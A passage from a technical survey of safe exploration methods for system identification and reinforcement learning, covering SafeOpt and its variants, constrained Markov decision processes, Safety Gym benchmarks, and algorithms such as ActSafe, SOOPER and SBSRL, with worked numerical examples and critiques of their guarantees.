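where J(t) holds the derivatives of the prediction with respect to θ. For a linear plant, J(t) contains only the measured state and input. In general it depends on θ as well, so how much an experiment will reveal depends on the very parameters it is meant to find.

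*Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Lee, Ziemann et al., 2024) gives the first finite-sample analysis of an active learning algorithm for a general class of nonlinear systems. In certain settings, the algorithm's excess cost falls at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Exploration directed at the control task also showed an advantage in simulations.

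*FLEX* (Blanke and Lelarge, 2023) explores nonlinear plants without a task weight, choosing each input to maximize the information gained at the next step. This requires little computation and works even when the dynamics change over time. In tests on standard control tasks, the resulting models performed competitively with other current methods. However, because FLEX looks only one step ahead, it can't plan a route to a distant informative state. Its criterion also doesn't distinguish parameters that matter for the task from those that don't.

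### Robot manipulation

A robot that handles objects has a few natural unknowns, such as mass, friction and the position of a joint. *ASID* (2024) uses a simulator with adjustable physical parameters to search for exploratory motions that maximize the Fisher information about those parameters. The robot then fits the simulator to the recorded motion. The task affects the exploration only through the choice of parameters, because the criterion measures information about them and not control cost.

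The simulated tests cover balancing a rod, manipulating a sphere, handling surfaces with several friction coefficients, and working with a jointed object. To balance a rod, for instance, a robot has to know where the rod's centre of mass is, and it can find out only by moving the rod in a way that reveals it.

One baseline collects data with a random policy. Another, a 2019 method by Kumar and colleagues, trains a neural network to infer the parameters and rewards motions that reduce the network's error. To test the two parts of its method separately, the paper also keeps the exploration but replaces the fitted simulator with a learned estimator. It reports that fitting the simulator is more stable and extrapolates better than a purely data-driven model. This matters for targeted exploration in general because well-chosen motions don't help if the estimator can't use the data.

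Fisher information doesn't account for damage. Striking an object hard may be the quickest way to measure its friction, but it may also knock the object off the table. A robot that chooses actions by Fisher information therefore needs separate limits on force and speed.

### What a power limit permits

In the linear theory, the only restriction on the experiment is a limit on average input power, which does little to keep the state small. Consider a stable plant with one state that keeps 99% of its value at each step, x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the noise w(t) has variance 1. White noise inputs of variance 1, acting alone, give the state a typical deviation of about 7, roughly the same as the plant's own noise does. A sinusoid of the same power with a period of about 630 steps, close to the frequency that Wagenmaker and colleagues use in one of their proofs, gives a typical deviation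 of 71 and peaks of 100, even though the input never exceeds 1.42.

The sinusoid is more informative about the plant's slow dynamics because it moves the state further. Comparisons at equal input power therefore favor directed excitation. Part of its advantage would disappear if both experiments had to keep the state within the same limits.

Wagenmaker and colleagues recognize the problem. They point out that large states help estimation but are highly undesirable in practice, and that on an unstable plant a power limit makes little sense. One remedy they suggest is to use many short runs. Another is to keep a known stabilizing gain K₀ in place, apply u = K₀x + v, and limit the power of v. They also propose a budget that includes the state,

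Σ [x(t)′Q₀x(t) + u(t)′R₀u(t)] ≤ Tγ²,

where Q₀ and R₀ set the price of disturbing the plant during the experiment and may differ from the weights in the control task. The left side is linear in the information matrix, so minimizing tr(HΓ⁻¹) under this budget remains a convex problem. If the budget is smaller than the cost of even the best controller, no experiment of sufficient length can meet it. The best inputs may also require feedback, whereas under a power limit alone a fixed signal is good enough up to a constant factor.

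They only sketch this extension. Like the 2019 program, it treats the covariance of state and input as the unknown. But the 2019 program enforces its constraints for every model in the credible region, while TOPLE plans with a single estimated model, so the actual deviations could exceed the state budget when the estimate is poor.

The 2025 finite-length design by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues still minimizes input energy without limiting the state, but the 2026 predictive controller described earlier restricts the predicted state.

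## Exploring inside a set known to be safe

A limit on the average size of the state still allows a single bad experiment to drive a machine into a wall. Other methods apply a limit to every experiment and test only settings that earlier data indicate are safe. The designer starts from a setting known to work, infers from its result which similar settings are also safe, and works outwards from there.

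### How SafeOpt certifies a new setting

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, introduced by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. An unknown function f gives the performance of each setting x on a finite list, and each test returns f(x) plus noise. SafeOpt looks for the setting with the highest f without testing any setting where f is below a threshold h.

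This is impossible unless nearby settings perform similarly, so SafeOpt makes two assumptions about smoothness. The designer has to supply a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. SafeOpt also models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of settings are jointly Gaussian. A kernel κ(x, x′) specifies the covariance between the values at x and x′, which is usually large when the two are close. After tests with results y, the prediction at x has mean and variance

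μ(x) = κ(x)′(C + σ²I)⁻¹y,

s²(x) = κ(x, x) − κ(x)′(C + σ²I)⁻¹κ(x),

where κ(x) lists the covariances between x and the tested settings, C contains the covariances among the tested settings, and σ² is the noise variance. The interval μ(x) ± βs(x) plays the part that the credible region played for linear models. SafeOpt intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same setting, which leaves a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x).

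Each round has four steps:

1. Certify every setting x′ for which l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x certified earlier.
2. List the expanders. These are certified settings whose upper bound is high enough that a good result could certify a new setting.
3. List the potential maximizers, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set.
4. Test the setting with the widest interval on either list, and update the model.

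The expanders are necessary because reaching a better region may require testing mediocre settings first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified setting with the highest upper bound. That rule sometimes skipped poor settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

If the assumptions hold and β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and, after a finite number of tests, identifies a setting within ε of the best one it can reach. It cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region. The required β depends on a bound on the norm of f, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the kernel.

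Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions, film ratings and recordings of rats' muscle responses to spinal stimulation. It very rarely chose unsafe settings, whereas an ordinary optimizer soon did.

### An example with one gain

Consider again the scalar plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and write the feedback as u = −gx. An engineer who doesn't know the plant wants to tune g in steps of 0.05, and every test must keep the average cost below 2. Let f(g) be 2 minus the cost, so that a gain is safe if f(g) ≥ 0. Wherever the cost is below 2, it changes by less than 5 per unit of g, so L = 5 is valid. (The cost is steeper closer to instability, but it would have to cross 2 before reaching those gains.)

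The engineer starts at g = 0.60, which is safe but far from the optimum of 1.00. Suppose the kernel has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a length scale of 0.3, each test measures f with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and β is 2. The table gives the intervals after two tests.

| g | True f(g) | Interval after testing 0.60 | Interval after also testing 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
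| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.27 to 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.05 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

A step of 0.05 can reduce the margin by up to 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the lower bound of 0.27 at 0.60 is just enough to certify 0.55 and 0.65. Both are expanders because their upper bounds exceed 0.25. Their intervals are equally wide, so the algorithm could test either one. Suppose it tests 0.65. The new lower bound of 0.39 certifies 0.70.

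After the second test, the upper bound at 0.55 is 0.23. That is too low for 0.55 to be the optimum or to certify 0.50 as safe, so SafeOpt does not test 0.55. In fact 0.50 is unsafe, with a cost of 2.09. The only candidate left is 0.70.

Continuing in this way, SafeOpt can certify every gain from 0.55 to 1.50, including the best one. The gains 1.55 and 1.60 are also safe, but f(1.50) is only 0.251, so SafeOpt would have to measure it to within about 0.001 before it could certify 1.55.

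### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to apply SafeOpt to a real robot. They tuned two gains of the position controller on a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In each test the drone had to shift its hovering position by 1 metre, and they calculated a quadratic cost over 5 seconds. The drone's built-in controller was proprietary, so they had no accurate model for calculating the gains.

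The list of settings contained 10,000 pairs of gains, some of which would certainly have crashed the vehicle. The initial pair was stable but slow. Safety meant that performance stayed above a threshold close to that of the initial controller. The threshold has to be a little lower than the initial performance, since otherwise the algorithm could not certify any neighbouring pair. (As printed, the formula puts the initial controller itself just below the threshold, so it probably contains a slip.)

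In 30 tests the algorithm never chose a pair below the threshold, and it ended with a controller that responded quickly and smoothly. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with the pair with the most uncertain prediction, and that pair makes the vehicle unstable.

The researchers changed SafeOpt in two ways that affect its guarantee. They set β to 2 instead of calculating it, and they dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they regarded as another parameter to tune. Their version certifies a setting as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound for it is above the threshold.

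A crash is different from a poor score, so a designer may want to limit a motor command or tilt angle separately from the score. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraint functions. A new setting must satisfy every constraint, but the evidence that it does can come from a different tested setting for each one.

### When one action limits the next

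SafeOpt can test any certified setting at any time because each test starts from scratch, but a robot that explores states has to travel through them. A flat patch at the bottom of a steep crater is safe to stand on, but a rover that enters may be unable to leave without crossing a dangerous slope. Methods for moving systems therefore certify a state only if the system can safely reach it and return.

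For a continuous plant, control engineers often obtain such a certificate from a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that decreases at every step under the chosen controller. If V decreases throughout the set where V ≤ c, the state cannot leave that set.

Suppose the scalar plant has an unknown nonlinear part d(x) and no noise, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(x(t)). With u = −x and V = |x|, V decreases whenever |d(x)| < 0.8|x|. If the data guarantee that |d(x)| is at most 0.4x², V decreases for all nonzero states between −2 and 2. The learner can then add test inputs as long as the next state stays in that range under every plausible d. If the new data halve the bound on d, the range grows to ±4, although a wall at 3 would still limit the states the learner may visit.

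Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues combined Lyapunov functions with learned models in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause write in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) that the guarantee that the learner explores enough relies on sampling the most uncertain points of a discretized domain, whether or not the task requires them.

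Model predictive control can also handle continuous states, as in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat and colleagues, 2025). Such controllers solve an optimization problem at every step, which Vignola, Lee and colleagues consider a significant computational burden. The algorithm in their *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses a policy for a whole episode. It draws random functions from a Gaussian process model of the dynamics and requires the policy to satisfy a tightened safety constraint under every one of them. Each episode must also collect enough information, so the algorithm departs from the policy that looks best only when that policy would collect too little.

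The proof requires enough samples that at least one is close to the true dynamics. For a plant with four state variables and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 8,900 samples if the norm bound is 2, and more than 200 trillion if it is 4. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, and that the method explored safely in simulation and on robot hardware. Their constraint applies to the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode may exceed the limit without violating the guarantee.

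### Expanding the safe set only where the task needs it

In the gain example, the best gain is 1.00, but SafeOpt may keep testing stronger gains to find how far the safe set extends. GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, avoids much of this testing. It acts as a filter around an ordinary optimizer that ignores safety.

GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of decisions that are safe with high probability and an optimistic set of decisions that might still be safe. The optimizer proposes a decision from the optimistic set. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE carries it out. Otherwise, it tests decisions from the pessimistic set that give information about the proposal's safety, until it certifies the proposal as safe or rules it out at the chosen accuracy. A priority rule selects these tests, for example by favouring decisions on a short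 path to the proposal.

GoOSE adds targeting to a robust method. In the worst case it needs as many tests as full exploration, because an optimizer could propose decisions all along the boundary. The number of tests it avoids therefore depends on the optimizer and the task, and can be measured only by experiment.

Turchetta and colleagues generated 800 grid worlds in which an agent had to find a safe path to a goal. GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than an algorithm that explores the whole safe set. They also simulated a Mars rover on terrain models from 16 sites and counted slopes above 25° as unsafe. GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% of the samples that full exploration needed.

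A rival method by Wachi and colleagues needed 38%. It cannot guarantee that it will find a path where one exists, and each step took about 14 times as much computing time as in GoOSE. But its rover travelled only 0.7% as much as in full exploration, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. A method that takes few samples can still drive the rover a long way, and Turchetta and colleagues note that a different priority rule could take travel into account.

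These experiments used a fixed β of 3 and no Lipschitz constant, so the proven guarantee does not cover them. The researchers say this choice ensures safety in practice and makes exploration more efficient than the theoretical value would.

### The number that users don't know

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, dispute that it is safe to replace the proven confidence bounds in SafeOpt and its variants with a rule of thumb. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had done this, usually by setting β to a constant 2, 3 or 4.

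In the original formula, Sui and colleagues set β² to 300γ log³(t/δ) plus a term for the norm, where t counts the tests and γ measures how much t tests can reveal. In the gain example with δ = 5%, this makes β about 178 at the first test. The lower bound at 0.60 would then be far below zero, and the engineer would have to repeat the test at 0.60 more than 900,000 times before the algorithm could certify a neighbouring gain.

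Fiedler and colleagues recommend a newer bound that a computer can evaluate directly from the data. With noise of standard deviation σ, it is

β = ‖f‖ + √(log det(I + C/σ²) + 2 log(1/δ)),

where ‖f‖ is the norm. SafeOpt with this β, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the original guarantee. But the user has to supply an upper bound on ‖f‖. If the bound is 3, the engineer in the example needs three tests at 0.60 before moving on. With a bound of 30 the number is about 75, and with 300 it is about 5,800.

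Engineers have no good way to choose between these values. If f is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ αᵢκ(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σ αᵢαⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and calculating it requires knowing f. Fiedler and colleagues review many other ways of expressing the norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. In the gain example, no bound exists if the list includes gains that leave the plant unstable, because their long-run cost is infinite.

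The researchers measured the consequences on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times per function. Final performance is the share of the possible improvement over the threshold that the algorithm achieved in 20 tests.

| Choice of β | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
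|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| From a norm bound of 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| From the true norm, 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| From a norm bound of 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

An underestimate leads to violations. An overestimate by a factor of two prevents most runs from starting, and even the correct value prevents almost a third of them from starting.

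With a constant β of 2, about 71% of the runs on the worst function finished without a violation, so one clean run in the quadrotor experiment is little evidence of how safe the setting was. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant β can be a useful heuristic when an occasional failure does little damage. They object to using one when the first failure destroys the machine or harms a patient, because the user then cannot tune β by trial and error.

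### Safety from a slope bound alone

Their main repair separates safety from prediction. In Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), a test at x with result y certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process only decides which certified setting to test next, so a bad kernel or a badly chosen β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, every test is safe with certainty. In the gain example with E = 0.02, a first result of 0.29 certifies 0.55 and 0.65, as before.

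In the comparison above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and reached a final performance of 91%. The lack of violations follows from the theorem, because the researchers calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows that LoSBO explores well when L is known, but it did not test whether engineers can find L. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO always explores enough, and they suspect that it would not in some unusual cases.

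The two groups disagree about which number is harder to obtain. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out the Lipschitz constant because it was awkward to specify, and Turchetta and colleagues because it is hard to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues prefer it because it has a physical meaning, as the fastest rate at which performance can change. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

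Estimating L from the first tests is risky. Between the gains 0.60 and 0.65, f changes at a rate of about 2.3 per unit. An engineer who rounded this up to 2.4 would certify 0.50 as safe, since 0.27 − 2.4 × 0.1 is still positive. But the slope between 0.50 and 0.55 is almost twice as steep, so the next test could break the limit.

SafeOpt and LoSBO also need a finite list of settings, which becomes impractically long with more than about three parameters. LoS-GP-UCB, another variant by Fiedler and colleagues, avoids the list by searching directly within balls around tested points, where the slope bound guarantees safety. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* uses only the Gaussian process to choose the most informative safe setting. It therefore doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, but safety again depends on the confidence intervals.

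### Cheaper estimates for a rover

The computing time for predictions from a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a local average. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety of a state as the weighted mean of the measurements within a distance λ (the Nadaraya–Watson estimator). On a finite grid, the algorithm stores only a few running sums for each cell. A new measurement changes only the sums of nearby cells, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data.

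The algorithm assumes a safe starting set, a known Lipschitz constant, noise with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian of known variance, and full knowledge of where each action leads. Only each state's safety and reward are unknown. The algorithm first explores until the uncertainty within the safe set falls below a chosen level, then maximizes reward there. Like the methods above, it certifies a state only if it can reach the state safely and return. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every visited state is safe, and that the final policy is nearly optimal within the safe set.

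The error bound for each estimate is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate. Lλ does not shrink, because each estimate averages over neighbouring cells whose true values may differ. With the paper's settings, L = 0.08 and λ = 1, the bound is about 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and it cannot fall below 0.08. The guarantee for the final policy therefore allows a loss of more than 0.16 in reward per step, however long the agent explores.

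Murali and colleagues compared the algorithm with SNO-MDP, a method based on Gaussian processes, on random grids and on a map of Martian terrain with a slope limit of 29°. On the Martian map, the algorithm took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, while SNO-MDP took 10.73. The algorithm had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. The learned policy also had a higher mean reward, 0.98 against 0.57.

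The paper also reports nearly three times as many certified safe states, 1,979 against 674. But the map has only 1,600 cells (40 × 40), and a sixth of them are unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of distinct safe cells. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because SNO-MDP ran with a constant β of 4.1 and a rule that stops its exploration early.

The Lipschitz constant is again the weak point. Murali and colleagues used the same value on Mars as on the random grids. With L = 0.08, the slopes of adjacent cells near the 29° limit must differ by less than 4°, which may not hold on cratered ground. The value also makes the algorithm cautious. It can use a cell to certify a neighbour only if the cell's measure of safety exceeds the threshold by at least 0.16, so no cell steeper than about 21.5° can be used this way.

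Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs more measurements than its rival to expand the safe set. That may suit a rover with a slow processor, but on a machine where each test causes wear, ten seconds of computing time is usually preferable to another test.

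## Safe exploration with neural-network policies

SafeOpt and related methods certify settings or states one at a time, which suits a controller with a few gains or a map with a few thousand cells. For a neural-network policy that turns camera images into motor commands, the settings are the network's weights. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trains policies with 750,000 weights, too many to list or test every possible combination. The more cautious methods therefore use a model of the plant to predict whether a policy is safe before running it.

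### Constrained Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, and every step yields a reward. The constrained version adds a cost that measures harm, such as 1 for every step spent touching an obstacle. If J_r(π, f) is the expected total reward of policy π in one episode on plant f, and J_c(π, f) is its expected total cost, the learner has to

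maximize J_r(π, f) subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can calculate the right penalty in advance. If it is too small the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing.

The definition says what the final policy must achieve but not what may happen on the way. If the learner uses policy π_n in episode n, a researcher can ask for any of these standards:

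- **At the end of training:** the final policy satisfies J_c ≤ d.
- **On average throughout training:** the mean of J_c over all the policies used is at most d.
- **In every episode:** with probability at least 1 − δ, every π_n satisfies J_c ≤ d.

Suppose the budget is 25 per episode and training lasts 1,000 episodes. An agent with a cost of 150 in each of the first 100 episodes and 10 in each of the rest has an average cost of 24. It meets the budget on average and at the end of training, even though its cost was six times the budget in each of the first 100 episodes.

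Even the every-episode standard limits only the expected cost. A policy that incurs zero cost in 39 out of 40 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other still meets a budget of 25.

### What the early algorithms failed to do

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a shared set of simulated tasks for measuring safety during training. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding fragile objects, forbidden areas and moving obstacles. The robots are a simple point-like vehicle, a car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. Each robot has all three objectives at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes in every episode.

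Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's reward and cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost budget was 25 per episode. The point-like robot and the car each trained for ten million steps, so an agent could make up to 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the budget on average.

They compared two algorithms that ignore the cost, PPO and TRPO, with three that take it into account. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO multiply the cost by a penalty λ, which rises while the cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead tries to satisfy the constraint at every policy update. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO's results set to 1.

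| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the budget on nearly every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget by the end of training but lost most of the reward. On the Doggo tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost none, although the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk. These results come from three random seeds per task and hand-tuned settings, so they may understate what each algorithm can do.

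The Lagrangian methods are not designed to satisfy the constraint in every episode, because λ rises only while the agent's cost is above the budget. Ray and colleagues point out that an agent must keep having accidents to learn from them if its algorithm neither stores past experience nor learns a model.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later applied a stricter test on Safety Gym and found that most of its baselines violated the constraint in most episodes. Its own algorithm, MASE, satisfied the constraint, but Wendl and colleagues object that MASE relies on an emergency stop that works in any state, which a fast-moving car does not have. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tightened the requirement differently by setting the cost tolerance of ten constrained algorithms to zero.

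### ActSafe: pessimistic about cost, curious about the model

ActSafe learns a model of the plant that gives a prediction μ_n(s, a) and an uncertainty σ_n(s, a) for each state s and action a. A model f is plausible if it stays within β_n σ_n of the prediction everywhere. The algorithm starts from a set of policies known to be safe and works in two phases. For a fixed number of episodes it ignores the task and solves

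maximize the expected sum of ‖σ_n(s, a)‖ over an episode, subject to J_c(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible f.

It then maximizes the reward under the same constraint. As in the 2019 convex program, the constraint applies to the worst case over a set of models, but here the models may be nonlinear.

In the idealized version, a new policy π joins the safe set if, for some policy π′ already in the set, the worst-case cost of π′ plus a distance D(π, π′) is at most d. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost per step is at most 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and both the cost and the next state change by at most one unit per unit of action. If the actions of the two policies differ by η, D is about 100,000η. If the worst-case cost of π′ is 10 below d, the new policy's actions may therefore differ from those of π′ by only about 0.0001. The condition is this strict because a small change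 in one action could, in the worst case, alter the cost of the whole remaining episode.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the budget. They also prove that, after enough episodes, the final policy is within ε of the best policy that such steps can reach. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth costs and dynamics, a safe starting policy and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics (the kind of norm bound that SafeOpt's users struggle to supply). The number of episodes shown to be sufficient includes a factor of T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode. For T = 100 and ε = 1, this factor is 10¹².

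The practical version drops the distance rule and only requires a policy to meet the budget under every plausible model. If the true plant is among these models, any such policy is safe on the plant, even if it is outside the original safe set. As and colleagues state that all such policies belong to that set, but a policy can have a low worst-case cost without resembling any policy certified so far.

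ActSafe was first tested with Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average prediction was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration method without constraints. Because it was more cautious, ActSafe reached a lower final reward than either.

For control from camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The agent first collected 200,000 steps of data (200 episodes at Safety Gym's standard length) without any safety requirement. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than CPO and two recent methods for control from images. Its reward was slightly lower than that of LAMBDA, one of those two methods.

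ActSafe's curiosity-driven exploration helped most when the agent received a reward only on reaching the goal. In three such tasks, ActSafe far outperformed a version that only pursued the reward, and it violated the constraint once. In a similar pole-balancing task, an agent that explored with uniformly random actions didn't learn a good model, even though it was free to act unsafely.

### A conservative policy in reserve

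ActSafe's first phase may perform badly at the task for as long as it lasts. Wendl and colleagues avoid a separate phase by starting from a policy that is safe but performs poorly, which an engineer might obtain from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act only while the old one could still take over safely. At each step t it checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

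Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the conservative policy afterwards, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the inequality fails, the agent takes the conservative policy's action instead.

Suppose the budget is 10, discounting is negligible and the cost so far is 3. SOOPER allows an action with Q = 5, but not one with Q = 8. Every action it allows leaves enough budget for the conservative policy to finish the episode, so the safety guarantee does not depend on how good the new policy is.

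SOOPER trains the new policy in simulated episodes that end whenever the conservative policy would take over. At that point, the simulation pays a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the conservative policy would still earn. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only if it can earn more by itself. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one:

maximize the expected discounted sum of reward + λ‖σ_n(s, a)‖,

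where the second term is a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. They also show that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. Regret includes the early episodes, whereas ActSafe's theorem bounds only the performance of the final policy. The regret bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

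The theorems require Gaussian noise, known smoothness constants and a conservative policy that is safe under every model plausible at the start. That policy must also have an expected cost no higher than the optimal policy's from every state. For a race car, it would have to avoid collisions at least as well as the optimal policy, even after taking over at a speed it would never reach on its own.

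To make Q pessimistic, SOOPER adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step. The theorem gives this multiple as

C (γ/(1 − γ)) (1 + √n) β/σ,

where n is the number of state variables and C bounds the cost and the kernel. With n = 4, γ = 0.99, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, the multiple is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add almost 6 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. With a budget of 25, the conservative policy would act from the very first step unless the average uncertainty along its path were below about 0.00004.

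In five simulated tasks, the experiments began with policies trained on the wrong dynamics. SOOPER met the budget throughout training in all five and performed at least as well as any baseline that also met it. The baselines were SAILR, which also intervenes with a backup policy, and two standard constrained algorithms, CRPO and a primal-dual method. SOOPER also met the budget when it controlled a pole from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when its conservative policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task.

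"Met the budget" here refers to an average, usually over 128 test runs of the current policy, so single runs could still have exceeded the budget.

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in both the actuators and the motion-capture system. The conservative policy came from a physics simulator. Across five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout and ended with roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy.

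### A finite set of sampled models

The worst case over all plausible models is usually too hard to compute, so the practical versions of ActSafe and SOOPER replace it with a penalty. The sampling-based algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, instead uses M sampled models f₁, …, f_M and chooses the policy for each episode by solving

maximize J_r(π, μ_n) subject to

J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model, and

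the expected sum of ‖σ_n(s, a)‖ over the episode ≥ a threshold.

The last constraint replaces the exploration bonus and changes which policy is chosen only when the policy with the highest predicted reward would collect too little information. If no safe policy reaches the threshold, learning ends because the model is accurate enough for every safe policy.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode meets the budget, learning ends after finitely many episodes, and the final policy is within ε of the best reachable policy. A policy is reachable if a continuous path of policies, all safe with some margin, connects it to the initial safe set.

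The theorem requires one of the sampled models to be within ζ of the true plant everywhere. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference:

Δ = ζ √n T² C_max/σ,

where C_max is the highest cost per step. For four state variables, 100 steps, σ = 0.1 and C_max = 1, keeping Δ below 1 requires ζ to be below 0.000005. The minimum of 8,900 samples mentioned earlier does not include this accuracy requirement, which makes the necessary number larger still.

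Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their tests with Gaussian processes. They compared three ways of drawing the samples, using the pendulum and the cart with five seeds each. The table gives the final reward (closer to zero is better) and the largest violation in any test run, averaged over the seeds.

| Way of sampling | Pendulum: reward | Pendulum: violation | Cart: reward | Cart: violation |
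|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions drawn once, before any data | −190 | 0 | −275 | 0 |
| New functions drawn after each episode | −196 | 0 | −275 | 0.025 |
| A new random draw at every time step | −185 | 0 | −275 | 0 |

The mean and spread of the cart violations imply that they all came from a single seed, with the largest about 0.13. The main experiments used a new draw at every time step because this is fast and matches ActSafe's procedure. The theorem does not cover per-step draws, because the simulated plant then doesn't follow a single model throughout an episode.

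On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes, respectively, before pursuing the reward. The theoretical value of the exploration threshold is hard to estimate, so Vignola and colleagues tuned it by hand and kept it fixed. If the threshold is too high, no policy can reach it, and the algorithm soon stops exploring.

They also tested a neural-network version on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. In 25 runs per task, it stayed within the safety budget throughout and earned more reward than the safe baselines, which included SOOPER. MBPO, a similar method without safety constraints, exceeded the budget on some tasks.

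The hardware trial used the same race-car setup as Wendl and colleagues, but began with 25,000 real transitions from a safe, slow policy, about seven minutes of driving. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL then trained for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. Even if none of the 225 episodes exceeded the budget, the true rate of violations could be as high as one in 75 episodes at 95% confidence.

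### Calibrated uncertainty and ensembles of networks

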